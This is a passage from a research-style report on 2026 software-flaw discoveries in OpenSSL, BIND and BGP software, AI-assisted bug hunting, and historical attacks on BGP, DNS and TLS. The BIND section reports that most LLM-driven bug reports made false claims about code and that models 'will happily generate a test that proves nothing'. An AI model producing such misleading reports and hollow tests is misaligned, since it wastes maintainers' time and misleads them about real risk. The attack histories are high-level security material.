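Simo Sorce of Red Hat reported the only Moderate flaw in April. Like Heartbleed, it could send leftover contents of memory to the other side of an exchange, but only in programs that used an uncommon way of agreeing keys and skipped a check. Quoc Tran of the security firm Xint.io reported the remaining flaw.

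AISLE had reported one of its three on 6 January, and Alex Gaynor of Anthropic reported it independently 63 days later. OpenSSL rated it Low because it could be triggered only on particular processors and with an unlucky arrangement of memory, could at worst crash a program, and was in an encryption mode that TLS doesn't use. According to Fort, the US National Vulnerability Database scored the same flaw 9.1 out of 10, or Critical. OpenSSL's rating seems much closer to the real danger, so counts of "critical" flaws based on such scores should be read with some care.

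In March, OpenSSL separately published a flaw that was closer to the handshake than almost any in these two batches. A TLS 1.3 server with a certain configuration could choose an older key agreement method even though both sides supported one designed to resist quantum computers. Viktor Dukhovni found the flaw and also wrote several of the year's fixes.

### June and August

In June, OpenSSL's list for version 3.6 grew by 17 flaws. Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [25th August 2026]*, added nine.

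| | January | April | June | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 12 | 7 | 17 | 9 |
| High | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Low | 10 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| In code for TLS or QUIC connections | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong result or leak without a crash | 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| AISLE among the finders | 12 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The seven June flaws that caused no crash are the best evidence that AI-assisted searches find a different kind of fault. These flaws could lead a program to accept forged messages or keys, trust a false root certificate, reveal a private key, or encrypt messages in a way that exposed them. OpenSSL credits Gaynor on all seven, alone on five of them. It does not credit Gaynor on any of the other ten June flaws, which were all memory errors, crashes or excessive memory use.

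This fits the view that models are good at finding logic flaws by reading code, but OpenSSL does not record how Gaynor found these flaws. Fort guesses that Gaynor used Anthropic's Mythos model for the April flaw. Gaynor has also worked on cryptographic software for years, and an expert might have found some of the seven without a model.

Only one of the June credits names a model, and it is for the most serious flaw in that batch. Thai Duong, one of the discoverers of POODLE in 2014, found the flaw "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". It was a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, in an old function for checking signatures. It might have let an attacker run code in some applications. Programs that used OpenSSL's newer functions for the same job were not vulnerable.

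In August, OpenSSL credited two low-severity flaws to Filipe Casal of Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI. Both could crash a program, and one was in TLS code. The only August flaw that gave a wrong result let two encryption methods accept certain forged messages. Billy Brumley, an academic at the Rochester Institute of Technology, reported it in July. Gaynor's June list had included a very similar mistake in two other methods, so whoever looked at that mistake had apparently missed this one.

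Of the 45 flaws in the four batches, ten were in code for TLS or QUIC connections. Five concerned QUIC, which OpenSSL has supported only since version 3.2. The other five were in optional features or in DTLS, the variant of TLS for connections that can lose packets. None was in the part of the handshake that every ordinary TLS connection uses. This is fairly good evidence that the core of OpenSSL's TLS code is in better shape than the rest of the library, since many capable people were searching OpenSSL for flaws in 2026 and had every reason to start with that core.

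### Several finders for one flaw

OpenSSL gave the date of each report for the 16 flaws it disclosed in April and August. Seven of them had more than one independent finder. Six people or teams reported one of the April flaws within seven weeks.

If a program contained a huge number of flaws and everyone found them at random, two people would seldom find the same one. So much overlap suggests that current methods can find only a limited number of flaws, and that fixing them makes a real difference. But people who use the same few models may also search the same parts of the code, in which case the overlap is weak evidence of how many flaws remain elsewhere. Fort's employer has an interest in the second view. Its website advertises six flaws that the company found in the program curl after systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had found none.

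Overlap also makes delays in fixing flaws more dangerous. AISLE reported one flaw to OpenSSL in January, and the fix came out in April. Anthropic found the same flaw in between, and an attacker could have found it too.

### What BIND's maintainers received

The Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), the non-profit organisation that maintains BIND, has published 186 BIND vulnerabilities since 1999, an average of six or seven a year. In December 2025 it joined a bounty programme, paid for by a project of the European Commission, that rewards people for reporting flaws. ISC's *How to report a security vulnerability, 101* (2026) gives the results:

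| Reports through the bounty programme | Number |
|---|---|
| Valid | 8 |
| Undecided | 8 |
| Dismissed | 134 |
| Total | 150 |

ISC received about as many reports in three months as it normally gets in ten years, and paused the programme to catch up. It blames language models for most of the surge. At this rate, maintainers have to work through about 19 reports for each valid one. Even if all eight undecided reports turn out to be valid, the valid share will be about 11%.

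The most common error was a false statement about what the code does. One report described a memory error in code that BIND never runs. Others described real behaviour that a different safeguard already makes harmless, or problems in testing tools that never reach users. Some described BIND working as intended, including one that objected that whoever controls a domain's name server can change the domain's records.

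ISC argues that most of these mistakes would disappear if people tried the supposed attack on a running copy of BIND, which is easy to set up. It also warns that "the LLMs will happily generate a test that proves nothing".

False reports also delay work on better ones. In April 2026, ISC had 53 possible vulnerabilities waiting in its confidential queue. BIND's own developers had raised 15 of them. ISC considers these fairly likely to be real, but they had been open for an average of 25 months, and the developers rarely had time to investigate them.

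Still, eight valid reports from a single programme in a few months is more than BIND usually receives in a year. Searches with language models produced many worthless reports but also found a historically large number of real flaws.

In *Prepare for more frequent BIND security updates* (2026), ISC describes reports arriving at over ten times the historic rate, some of them from its own analysis with language models. It changed its practices for at least the rest of the year:

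- Security fixes may come in every monthly release, where ISC had tried to limit them to one release a quarter.
- The next stable version of BIND will not appear before the end of 2026.
- Developers no longer work out exactly which minor release introduced a flaw.
- ISC publishes the test that reproduces a flaw together with the fix, because most people could now get such a test from a language model anyway.
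- ISC may assign CVEs to more flaws of medium severity.

Other projects are under similar strain. According to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026), participants at a July conference said that the ability to fix flaws had to keep up with the ability to find them, and asked organisations that depend on open-source software to contribute money, expertise and patches.

### BIND's advisories, March to October

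ISC disclosed four BIND flaws in March, six in May, nine in July, 14 in September and four in October. The total of 37 in eight months is more than five times the yearly average. Part of the rise may be because ISC is now willing to assign CVEs to medium flaws, since seven of the 14 in September had that rating, according to 面 (2026), in *BIND 9の脆弱性*. But the seven flaws rated High in September are about as many as BIND usually has in a year.

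In ISC's announcements, Křížek (2026), in *ISC has disclosed four vulnerabilities in BIND 9*, and Kępień, in May and July, give each flaw a short title that usually indicates its class.

| Class, judged by title | March | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive use of resources | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash or memory error | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong answer or bypassed rule | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Unclear | 0 | 1 | 0 |
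| Total | 4 | 6 | 9 |

The four July flaws in the third row are the most interesting. They include a way to poison the cache and a way around DNSSEC validation, and a program with such a flaw keeps running with no obvious sign of a problem. At least five of the nine July flaws concerned DNSSEC, which ResolverFuzz had switched off during its tests. Any fuzzer that could sign its records properly and had the correct answers to compare against could have found these DNSSEC flaws.

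*ISC Patches 14 Vulnerabilities in BIND 9 Security Update* (Arghire, 2026) reports that September's batch again included both cache poisoning and denial-of-service flaws. The worst for an operator may have been one that let an unauthenticated attacker crash the server through DNS-over-HTTPS, which sends DNS queries inside an encrypted web connection. ISC knew of no attacks that used any of the flaws, according to *BIND 9 Update Fixes 14 Flaws, Including an Unauthenticated Crash Over DNS-over-HTTPS* (The Hacker News, 2026).

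All four October flaws were rated High, according to 面. One was a memory corruption flaw that might let an attacker run code on the server, though the attacker would first have to capture a signed message from somebody else. ISC's *CVE-2026-94300* (2026) lists affected versions as far back as 9.11.0, so many years of fuzzing had missed the flaw. ISC found it in internal testing, and Dave Aitel of OpenAI found it independently.

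ISC's announcements do not name the people who find flaws, but its advisories do. In July, ISC (2026) thanked Qifan Zhang of Palo Alto Networks for finding one flaw. This is apparently the same Qifan Zhang who worked on ResolverFuzz and on the formal analysis of DNSSEC, and who shares a credit for one of OpenSSL's June flaws. Many successful finders seem to have long experience with the protocol. ISC similarly observes that a handful of investigators sent in the valid reports to its bounty programme.

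### Much less to report on BGP

There is far less public evidence about BGP software. The catalogue rarely records how FRRouting's 2026 flaws were found, and the MikroTik flaws that researchers found with AI in September did not involve BGP.

FRRouting's code is open, so a model can read it as easily as OpenSSL's. The lack of flaws credited to models may mean that fewer people have looked, or that those who found flaws did not mention their tools. Cisco and Juniper routers are harder to study this way because the companies do not publish most of their source code, so a searcher has to work from the compiled program.

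### Google's count of AI-discovered flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers flaws in all kinds of software between January 2025 and August 2026. Monthly disclosures more than doubled during 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

*AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 50% of the flaws Google judged likely to be AI-discovered could let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 39% of these flaws Low risk and 58% Medium, compared with 69% and 28% of the others.

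By these figures, about 3% of flaws in each group were rated above Medium. The AI-discovered flaws were more serious only in that more of them were Medium instead of Low. Google attributes the difference to research programmes pointing AI agents at important infrastructure and sensitive code. People who looked only at such code would also find fewer trivial flaws.

The data also undercount AI's share of discoveries. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) explains that CVE records have no standard label for AI discovery, and that cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE. The flaws that Google could identify as found by AI may be the ones whose finders had a product to promote.

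Of the 12 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE found in January, two (17%) might have let an attacker run code, compared with 50% in Google's general pattern. With only 12 flaws, the difference could easily be chance, but it would also make sense if the easier routes to running code in OpenSSL had been closed years ago.

Very few flaws lead to attacks. According to Markovic, Google saw attackers use 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or about one in 431. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reports a rate of 1.3% for both AI-discovered flaws and all others. The two studies presumably counted in different ways, but The Next Web's comparison suggests that attackers do not favour flaws found by AI.

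Attackers can still move quickly. An AI agent from the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and one group was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure. Google calls the exploitation of AI-discovered flaws an early indicator and not yet a trend. Its researchers attribute most of the growth in attacks to flaws that vendors had already patched, and think attackers may be using AI to work out what a patch repairs (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

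BIND operators who used to install one security release a quarter now have to install one most months, and they have less time to do it before somebody uses the patch to develop an attack.

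## How have BGP, DNS and TLS been attacked in practice?

In most of the best-documented attacks on BGP, DNS and TLS, the attackers announced addresses that belonged to someone else, logged in to a victim's account, or convinced a certificate authority that they controlled a victim's domain. These attacks didn't need a flaw in the software that implements the protocols.

Accidental diversions of traffic can look much like attacks from outside. People usually call a deliberate diversion a hijack and an accidental one a leak. But *A Brief History of the Internet’s Biggest BGP Incidents*, published by LACNIC, the Latin American address registry, notes that some incidents are partly deliberate and partly accidental, and that nobody knows the intent behind others.

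### BGP

In the table, "trust" means that the attacker or careless operator relied on a weakness in the BGP specification, which includes no check on who may announce a block.

| Incident | What made it possible | Deliberate? |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2008 | Trust | Only the block inside Pakistan |
| Research announcement, 2010 | Flaw in Cisco's software | No |
| Amazon's DNS addresses, 2018 | Trust | Yes |
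| KLAYswap and Celer Bridge, 2022 | Trust, and certificate checks that depend on routing | Yes |
| Apple and Rostelecom, 2022 | Trust | Unknown |
| Orange España, 2024 | Stolen account | Yes |
| Malformed announcement, May 2025 | Flaws in Juniper's and Arista's software | Probably not |
| Chinese carriers, June to October 2026 | Trust | Apparently |
| Softaculous, August 2026 | Trust, and certificate checks that depend on routing | Yes |
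| Bitcoin miners, November 2026 | Trust, and unencrypted connections | Yes |

In February 2008, the Pakistani government ordered internet providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom announced a small block of YouTube's addresses, apparently to trap the traffic inside the country. According to *YouTube Hijacking*, a case study by the European address registry RIPE NCC, the company's upstream provider forwarded the announcement to the rest of the internet. YouTube was unreachable in much of the world for more than an hour.

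According to Romijn's *RIPE NCC and Duke University BGP Experiment*, the 2010 incident began when the two organisations sent out an experimental route with an unusual optional attribute, which disrupted a small but significant share of internet traffic for about 30 minutes. The attribute was valid, but some Cisco routers damaged it before passing it on, so neighbouring routers closed their BGP sessions with them, as the protocol's error-handling rules then required. Nextgov's *Researchers knock part of the Internet offline* (2010) reports that the disruption affected more than 60 countries and that Cisco fixed the flaw.

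Similar accidents happened later. A research announcement in early 2019 made FRRouting routers drop their sessions, and the researchers abandoned the experiment after operators complained. In May 2025, Juniper routers passed on a malformed attribute, and Arista routers that received it closed their sessions. The flaws that Cartwright-Cox and Forescout looked for in routers had therefore already caused outages, but no one has shown that an attack caused any of them.

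Thieves have preferred to hijack routes. On 24 April 2018, attackers used a provider in Columbus, Ohio, to announce five blocks of addresses belonging to Amazon's DNS service. The attackers' name servers answered queries for one site, the cryptocurrency wallet MyEtherWallet, and directed its users to a server in Russia. The hijack lasted about two hours, according to Virus Bulletin's *$150k in cryptocurrency stolen through combined BGP-DNS hijack* (2018). Cloudflare's *BGP leaks and crypto currencies* reports that the hijack also put false answers in Cloudflare's public resolver in 11 cities, while the resolver worked normally elsewhere.

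The thieves' fake wallet site didn't have a valid certificate, so browsers displayed a warning, and the victims were those who clicked through it. On 3 February 2022, attackers avoided such a warning when they hijacked addresses of the South Korean company Kakao, whose server supplied code to the cryptocurrency exchange KLAYswap. Princeton CITP's *Attackers exploit fundamental flaw in the web's security* explains that the hijack also diverted the certificate authority's check on who controlled the site, so the attackers passed it and got a valid certificate.

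KLAYswap's users lost about $1.9 million in two hours, according to The Record's *KlaySwap crypto users lose funds after BGP hijack*. The attackers who hijacked Celer Bridge, a currency conversion service, in August 2022 also got a TLS certificate. They stole about $235,000, according to APNIC's *What can be learned from BGP hijacks targeting cryptocurrency services?* (2022).

Since 2025, industry rules have required certificate authorities to repeat the control check from several places on the internet. This helps if a hijack reaches only some networks, but one in August 2026 spread almost everywhere. For about 33 hours, with an 11-hour pause in the middle, an attacker diverted traffic meant for the update server of Softaculous, the company that makes Virtualizor, a program for managing virtual servers. Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026) reports that Let's Encrypt, a free certificate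 authority, issued a valid certificate because the hijack also diverted its check. The attacker then delivered a malicious update to a handful of customers' servers.

All 368 routers that feed RIPE's monitoring system carried the false route at some point, and about 72% were using it at a typical moment during the two waves. RPKI didn't help, because the false path ended with the rightful network's number. Kentik's *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* adds that the signed record also allowed announcements of blocks as small as the hijacked one. If the record had covered only the large block that the host, Hetzner, was announcing, networks that enforce RPKI would have rejected the false route. The diversion stopped within minutes when Hetzner announced the small block itself, but the attack resumed after that announcement ended.

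The 2026 campaign against Chinese ISPs began with false origins and later used false paths. In June and early July, two networks announced 13 small blocks belonging to China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom, usually for a few minutes at a time. No signed record covered any of the 13, so RPKI could not flag the announcements. From 19 July, one of the networks instead inserted itself into paths that ended at the real carriers, which RPKI doesn't detect either. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) counted 1,294 China Mobile blocks with such paths in a snapshot on 1 August.

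Hijackers next targeted Bitcoin miners, who usually join a pool that gives their machines work and shares the rewards. Most of the machines connect to the pool without encryption or any check on its identity. In November 2026, hijackers diverted miners to an impostor pool, which kept their rewards. Braiins' *SECURITY ALERT* describes four episodes on 20 November, mostly in Europe, that each affected between 1,050 and 1,600 mining sites. Braiins runs a pool, sells mining software and offers fixes for the problem, so it has some interest in presenting the threat as large. The diverted rewards came to less than $17,000, according to EconoTimes' *Braiins Says BGP Campaign Affected More Than 1,000 Mining Sites* (2026). A thief who used the same method in 2014 made about $83,000.

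In the Orange España attack, unlike the others, the attacker didn't need to announce any routes. On 3 January 2024, someone logged in to the Spanish operator's account at the RIPE NCC and published false RPKI records for its addresses. Networks that enforce RPKI then rejected Orange's genuine routes, and many of its customers lost their connections for about three hours. The Record reports that researchers traced the login to an employee's computer infected with password-stealing malware. APNIC's *Digging into the Orange España Hack* (2024) argues that RPKI was the means of the attack but not its cause, just as a router wouldn't be the cause if someone stole its password. That seems right, though a stolen registry account does more damage as more networks enforce the records.

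It is sometimes unclear whether a routing incident was an attack or a mistake. Rostelecom, Russia's largest internet provider, announced some of Apple's addresses for about 12 hours in July 2022, stopping after Apple had announced smaller blocks to win its traffic back. TechRadar's *Did Russia's biggest ISP just try and steal Apple network traffic?* reports that neither company had explained what happened. A mistake is plausible, since the Internet Society's *Not just another BGP Hijack* (2020), about an earlier Rostelecom incident, attributes most routing incidents to configuration errors. The security company Curator counted 11 route leaks in one quarter of 2026, according to Antipov's *Интернет лихорадит* (2026).

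Other hijackers take unused addresses so that no one complains. Spamhaus' *The NTT network that isn't NTT* describes a network that posed as the Japanese carrier NTT and announced dormant addresses belonging to Siemens and others.

Spies can also get a carrier's traffic by breaking into its routers. Salt Typhoon, a group the US government links to China, got into American phone companies' networks this way. Investigators have described the group using stolen logins and old flaws in management features, not flaws in BGP.

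### DNS

In July 2008, weeks after Dan Kaminsky demonstrated how to poison DNS resolvers, attackers planted false records in an AT&T resolver in Austin, Texas. Some of its users who tried to reach Google got a fake page with advertisements. Fixes were already available, and confirmed cases have been uncommon since operators installed them.

Attackers still forge DNS answers at times. In 2014, researchers at the CERT Coordination Center in Pittsburgh found signs in archived DNS data that someone had poisoned caches to divert email. An attacker inside an internet provider doesn't have to guess a query's details, because they can change the answers in transit. The security company Volexity reported in 2024 that a Chinese-linked group had done this to replace software updates with malware.

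The best-known attack on DNS came on 21 October 2016, when a flood of traffic overloaded Dyn, a company that ran name servers for many large websites. Twitter, Netflix, Reddit and others became unreachable for many users, although their own servers were working. The traffic came mostly from cameras, home routers and similar devices infected with Mirai, a program that spread by trying factory-set passwords. One participant, who was a minor at the time, later pleaded guilty and said the target was Sony's PlayStation network, which would mean the attack wasn't aimed at the other sites that depended on Dyn.

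Governments have relied more on changing DNS records at their source. In the DNSpionage campaign, revealed in late 2018, attackers altered the DNS records of government bodies and companies in Lebanon, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere, which let them read logins and email on the way to the real servers. In January 2019, the US government ordered its civilian agencies to check their DNS records within ten days. In April, Cisco's Talos researchers described Sea Turtle, a separate and probably state-sponsored operation against at least 40 organisations in 13 countries. Its operators used phishing and known flaws in other software to break into registrars, which sell domain names, and registries, which run whole domain endings such as a country's. Once they controlled a domain's records, they could also get valid certificates for it.

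Attackers used the same approach against three country-code top-level domains in September 2026. They took over .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa), changed DNS records and got certificates for several Google domains. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) says that Chrome blocked the certificates and that Google worked with the certificate authorities to revoke them. Google's own systems were intact, and it saw no sign that the certificate authorities had done anything wrong.

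The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) found 12 certificates for Google and YouTube names in the public logs where authorities record the certificates they issue. Based on the times it lists, the fastest revocation came 34 hours after the certificate was first logged, and the slowest more than six and a half days after. The outlet searched for only a few names, and CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* gives a higher count.

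However the attackers got into the registries, the resolvers worked correctly, passing on the records they received from the servers they were supposed to query. Even DNSSEC offers limited protection in such a case, because the registry vouches for the keys of every domain below it.

### TLS

The most damaging attacks on TLS have targeted certificate authorities. In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued 531 false certificates, including one that was valid for any Google site. Somebody used that certificate to intercept Google traffic in Iran. The security company Fox-IT counted about 300,000 affected IP addresses, nearly all Iranian.

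DigiNotar had noticed the intrusion in July but didn't announce it. The fraud came to light in late August because Chrome had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites should use. An Iranian user got a warning and asked about it on a Google forum. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and the company was bankrupt within a month. A few months earlier, an attacker had used a stolen account at a partner of Comodo, another authority, to get nine certificates for sites including Google, Yahoo and Skype.

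Carelessness caused most of the later cases. TurkTrust, a Turkish authority, mistakenly gave two customers certificates that let them issue certificates for any site, and one of these ended up in a device that inspected a city agency's traffic. Symantec's staff issued test certificates for Google's domains without permission. Browser makers then found wider problems and stopped trusting Symantec's certificates in 2018. A Croatian authority, Fina, issued 12 certificates for Cloudflare's public resolver between February 2024 and August 2025 without asking Cloudflare. Nobody appears to have abused them, partly because few programs other than Microsoft's trusted Fina.

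Google developed the public certificate logs largely in response to the DigiNotar breach. The logs let a site's owner spot a false certificate, but only if the owner checks them. Fina's certificates were in the logs for more than a year before anyone reported them, and Cloudflare admitted that it should have caught them sooner.

Confirmed attacks that exploited design weaknesses in TLS, such as POODLE and Logjam, are hard to find. The clearest attack on cryptography in this area targeted software updates. Flame, a spying program discovered in the Middle East in 2012, carried a forged certificate that made it look like Microsoft software. Its makers had exploited a known weakness in MD5, an old method for computing the short fingerprint that a certificate authority signs. Website certificates use the same format, and browser makers had already been phasing out MD5.

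### The catalogue of exploited flaws

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public list of flaws that attackers have used. CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* has more than 1,300 entries. It sorts them by vendor and product, so counting those that concern one protocol means judging each entry. At least five belong to BGP, DNS or TLS software:

- Heartbleed, the out-of-bounds read in OpenSSL;
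- a 2020 flaw in Windows that made it accept forged certificates;
- a 2020 flaw in Microsoft's DNS server that let an attacker run code, with a severity score of 10 out of 10 in *CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV)*, a copy of the list;
- a 2024 flaw in Palo Alto Networks' firewalls, which an outsider could restart with a malicious DNS packet;
- a 2017 flaw in Cisco's handling of a BGP extension, which could restart a router or corrupt its routes.

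Two of the five flaws cause crashes, one is a leak, one lets an attacker run code, and one is a logic error. There are at least five, but even several times that number would be a small part of the catalogue. Many other entries concern remote-access devices that use TLS, but most of those flaws are in the login pages and file handling around the TLS code.

The catalogue is a poor measure of when attacks happened. CISA added Heartbleed in May 2022, eight years after the attacks began (Flashpoint, *CISA Adds Five ‘New’ Exploits to KEV Catalog, Including 2014’s Heartbleed Vulnerability*). The catalogue also omits route hijacks and stolen registry accounts, because it only includes flaws with a CVE.

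### Attacks with flaws that automated search found

No published account confirms an attack on BGP software or route validators that used a flaw found by automated search. There is also no confirmed account of an attack that used the OpenSSL and BIND flaws people found with language models in 2026.

Heartbleed is a partial exception, since one of its two discoverers was working on a fuzzing tool, and the confirmed attacks came after the announcement. A BIND flaw from 2015 is probably another partial exception. Jonathan Foote, who was fuzzing DNS servers with AFL that summer, reported a way to crash BIND with a single message. The security company Sucuri saw attacks within days of the disclosure. These attackers used flaws that defenders had already published, so they did not have to search for them.

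Attackers also took up the amplification method found with Geneva, but it didn't exploit BGP, DNS or TLS software.

This is only weak evidence that attackers don't search these programs for flaws. Someone who finds a flaw by fuzzing and uses it quietly has no reason to say how they found it, and the victim can seldom tell. When a router or resolver crashes and restarts, its operator may well blame an ordinary bug. Easier methods also work, and a thief who can hijack an address block for two hours may see little point in spending months looking for flaws in a validator.

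### What the record leaves out

Most attacks on record are ones that someone could see and chose to publish. Volunteers and registries around the world archive routes, and certificates appear in public logs, but there is no comparable record of registrar logins or the contents of resolvers' caches. Route hijacks and false certificates are therefore probably overrepresented compared with stolen accounts and cache poisoning.

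Investigators can underestimate an attack even when they have public data. BGPKIT first searched the archives for false origins and concluded that the Chinese campaign had ended on 7 July. It then searched whole paths and found activity that continued until 14 October. Its daily snapshots would still miss a false route that appeared and vanished between them. Virtualizor can't list all the servers that received the malicious update, because their requests went to the attacker's machine and don't appear in the company's logs.

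Cryptocurrency thefts are easy to spot because the victims notice the loss at once and the payments are public. A spy who copies traffic and forwards it leaves the victim's service working, and the victim may have reasons not to disclose the attack after finding out. DigiNotar stayed silent about its breach for weeks, and Flame had been spreading for at least two years before outsiders identified it. Espionage is almost certainly more common than published cases suggest, and some of it may rely on software flaws that nobody else has found.

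## Do automated search and human attackers find different flaws?

Automated search has mostly found mistakes in code, but most recorded attackers did not need them. This may be because searchers and attackers want different things, or because they leave different records. Very little research compares them directly. The closest study compares a fuzzer's results with the published problems of route validators.

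### A fuzzer against the public record

Jacobsen and colleagues extended CURE, a validator fuzzer from 2023, and ran it on each type of RPKI record in three separate one-hour runs. CURE gave about 20 million test records to Routinator, rpki-client and Fort and logged every disagreement. After one minute, more than 99% of the logged disagreements were duplicates, so they added a program that grouped disagreements by which validators accepted the record, which error messages appeared and which lines of code rejected it. This left 61 distinct disagreements.

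Of the 61 cases, 23 were attributed to the standards, because the rules contradicted each other, left cases open or used undefined terms. In the other 38, a validator did not follow a clear rule. The fuzzer also found one flaw that crashed Fort and another that crashed Routinator.

The researchers then collected known problems from academic papers, the CVE catalogue and the validators' GitHub bug trackers, and merged reports that had the same cause. They also wrote a crawler that downloaded the records published worldwide and looked for faults in the repositories.

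| Source | What they searched | Distinct problems | Also in another source | Blamed on the standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 22 papers | 35 | 11 | 23 |
| CVE catalogue | 40 entries | 32 | 13 | 12 |
| GitHub | 601 reports | 49 | 5 | 23 |
| Fuzzer | 3 validators | 61 | 1 | 23 |
| Crawler | 99 repositories | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The paper's introduction blames the standards for seven CVEs, not 12, so the last column is only a rough guide.

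Only one of the 61 disagreements the fuzzer found appeared in another source, and it was probably the naming issue that had made Fort reject Amazon's records. This comparison can't show that fuzzers find flaws that people miss.

The main problem is that the fuzzer ran on current versions of the validators, and developers had already fixed most of the older problems. This makes it unreliable to estimate the total number of problems the way ecologists count animals. They catch, mark and release some animals, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that no animals leave between the catches, but developers had removed most of the first catch, the 49 problems from GitHub. With the fuzzer's 61 problems as the second catch and one problem in both, the method would give 49 × 61 / 1, or about 3,000 problems in three programs.

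The older sources also include the results of earlier fuzzing, including CURE's, so they don't represent human discovery alone. They also overlap little, with only five of the 49 GitHub problems appearing elsewhere. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that researchers seldom open GitHub reports and that people who do seldom write papers. Some of the difference between sources therefore reflects where people publish rather than what they can find.

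Disagreements between validators are also not always vulnerabilities. In 16 of the 38 cases of rule-breaking, a validator accepted extra content that the standards forbid, and the researchers say this rule isn't critical to security. In 20 more, a validator skipped a check on a value. When the researchers compared the validators on the real worldwide records in January 2025, they found only two lasting causes of disagreement. One affected up to five entries in the output, and the other affected 11.

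Jacobsen and colleagues argue that any disagreement is a weakness, since networks should all reach the same decision about a route. They add that an address holder could trigger a disagreement with a harmless change. The Amazon case supports them, because thousands of address blocks lost protection without anyone noticing. But the reviewers who accepted the paper asked whether some disagreements were legitimate choices by developers.

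None of the five sources records an attack, so the study compares a fuzzer with other researchers and developers, not with attackers.

A fairer test is to run an automated search on old software that still contains flaws other people found. Hanno Böck did this with old OpenSSL code and showed that fuzzing could find Heartbleed, which a person could also find by reading the code.

### How often two people find the same flaw

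A flaw that one person finds and keeps secret is more dangerous if somebody else is likely to find it too. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) measured such rediscovery using 25,358 security reports on Chromium, the open-source basis of Google Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox.

A second person independently reported 8.6% of the flaws in released versions of Chromium and 9.3% of those in released versions of Firefox. In development versions, the rates were 4.3% for Chromium and 12.4% for Firefox. Earlier estimates are similar, such as 7.7% for flaws in Microsoft's security bulletins.

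These figures probably understate how often two people find the same flaw, because attackers do not file reports and bug hunters may not report a flaw if they know that duplicates earn no reward. Second reports were most common in the first days after the original and then became rare, though they never quite stopped. Atefi and colleagues take this as a sign that easy flaws are limited in number, while others can stay hidden for a long time.

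The overlap was far higher among OpenSSL's flaws of April and August 2026, at seven of 16 (44%), but the sample is small and many people were searching that library at once. The chance that a second party finds a given flaw in TLS or DNS software could therefore range from a few percent to nearly half, depending on how many people are looking.

Fuzzers and language models can also find the same flaws. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) describes a system based on language models that found a flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, one day after the V8 team's own fuzzers did. The developers still thanked the researchers because their report, unlike the fuzzers', explained the cause.

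Two other studies tested whether one model can find flaws that another has already found. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave small, cheap models unpatched software containing 95 published flaws that AISLE's system had discovered. The best result was 65 of the 95. The flaws that every model missed were concentrated in infrastructure code written in C, the language of OpenSSL and BIND. The researchers work for AISLE, but their result does not favor the company, since it suggests that cheaper tools could find much of what its system found.

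*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) reports much lower rates. Three models each had three attempts at finding each of six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos model. The best model identified the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, another in 1 and the weakest in none. A plausible but different flaw in the same file did not count. Six flaws are too few for a firm rate, but the two studies together suggest that rediscovery depends heavily on the flaw and the type of code.

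### Who finds which flaws

Atefi and colleagues also compared the flaws that browser makers found with their own staff and tools with those that outside hunters reported. The differences were statistically significant in both Chromium and Firefox. In Chromium, the browser's makers most often found reads or writes outside the bounds of a piece of memory, while outsiders most often reported the use of memory that the program had already released. In Firefox, the most common type of flaw was the same in internal and external reports, but the two sets of reports tended to concern different parts of the browser.

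Atefi and colleagues could identify only 55 flaws that attackers had used, 37 in Chromium and 18 in Firefox. Memory-bounds errors were the most common class here too. Attackers differed from outside hunters more in where they looked. All 37 of the Chromium flaws were in released versions, compared with 78.9% of the flaws outside hunters reported, and hunters reported few flaws in the part of Firefox that attackers exploited most. Atefi and colleagues warn that 55 cases may be too few to generalise from.

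Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws in Firefox in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes about 345 of the 423 to language models, 41 to outside reporters, and roughly 37 to other internal methods, including fuzzing. Outside reporters and other internal methods together found about 78 flaws, more than the usual monthly total for 2025, so the models seem mostly to have found flaws that the other methods would not have found that month.

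Some of these flaws were 15 or 20 years old, and fuzzers had missed one for years. One was an over-read in the code that handles DNS records, which a malicious DNS server could trigger. But people may be able to find such flaws too. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* reports that Mozilla thinks an elite human researcher could have found all 271 flaws that Mythos found for one release.

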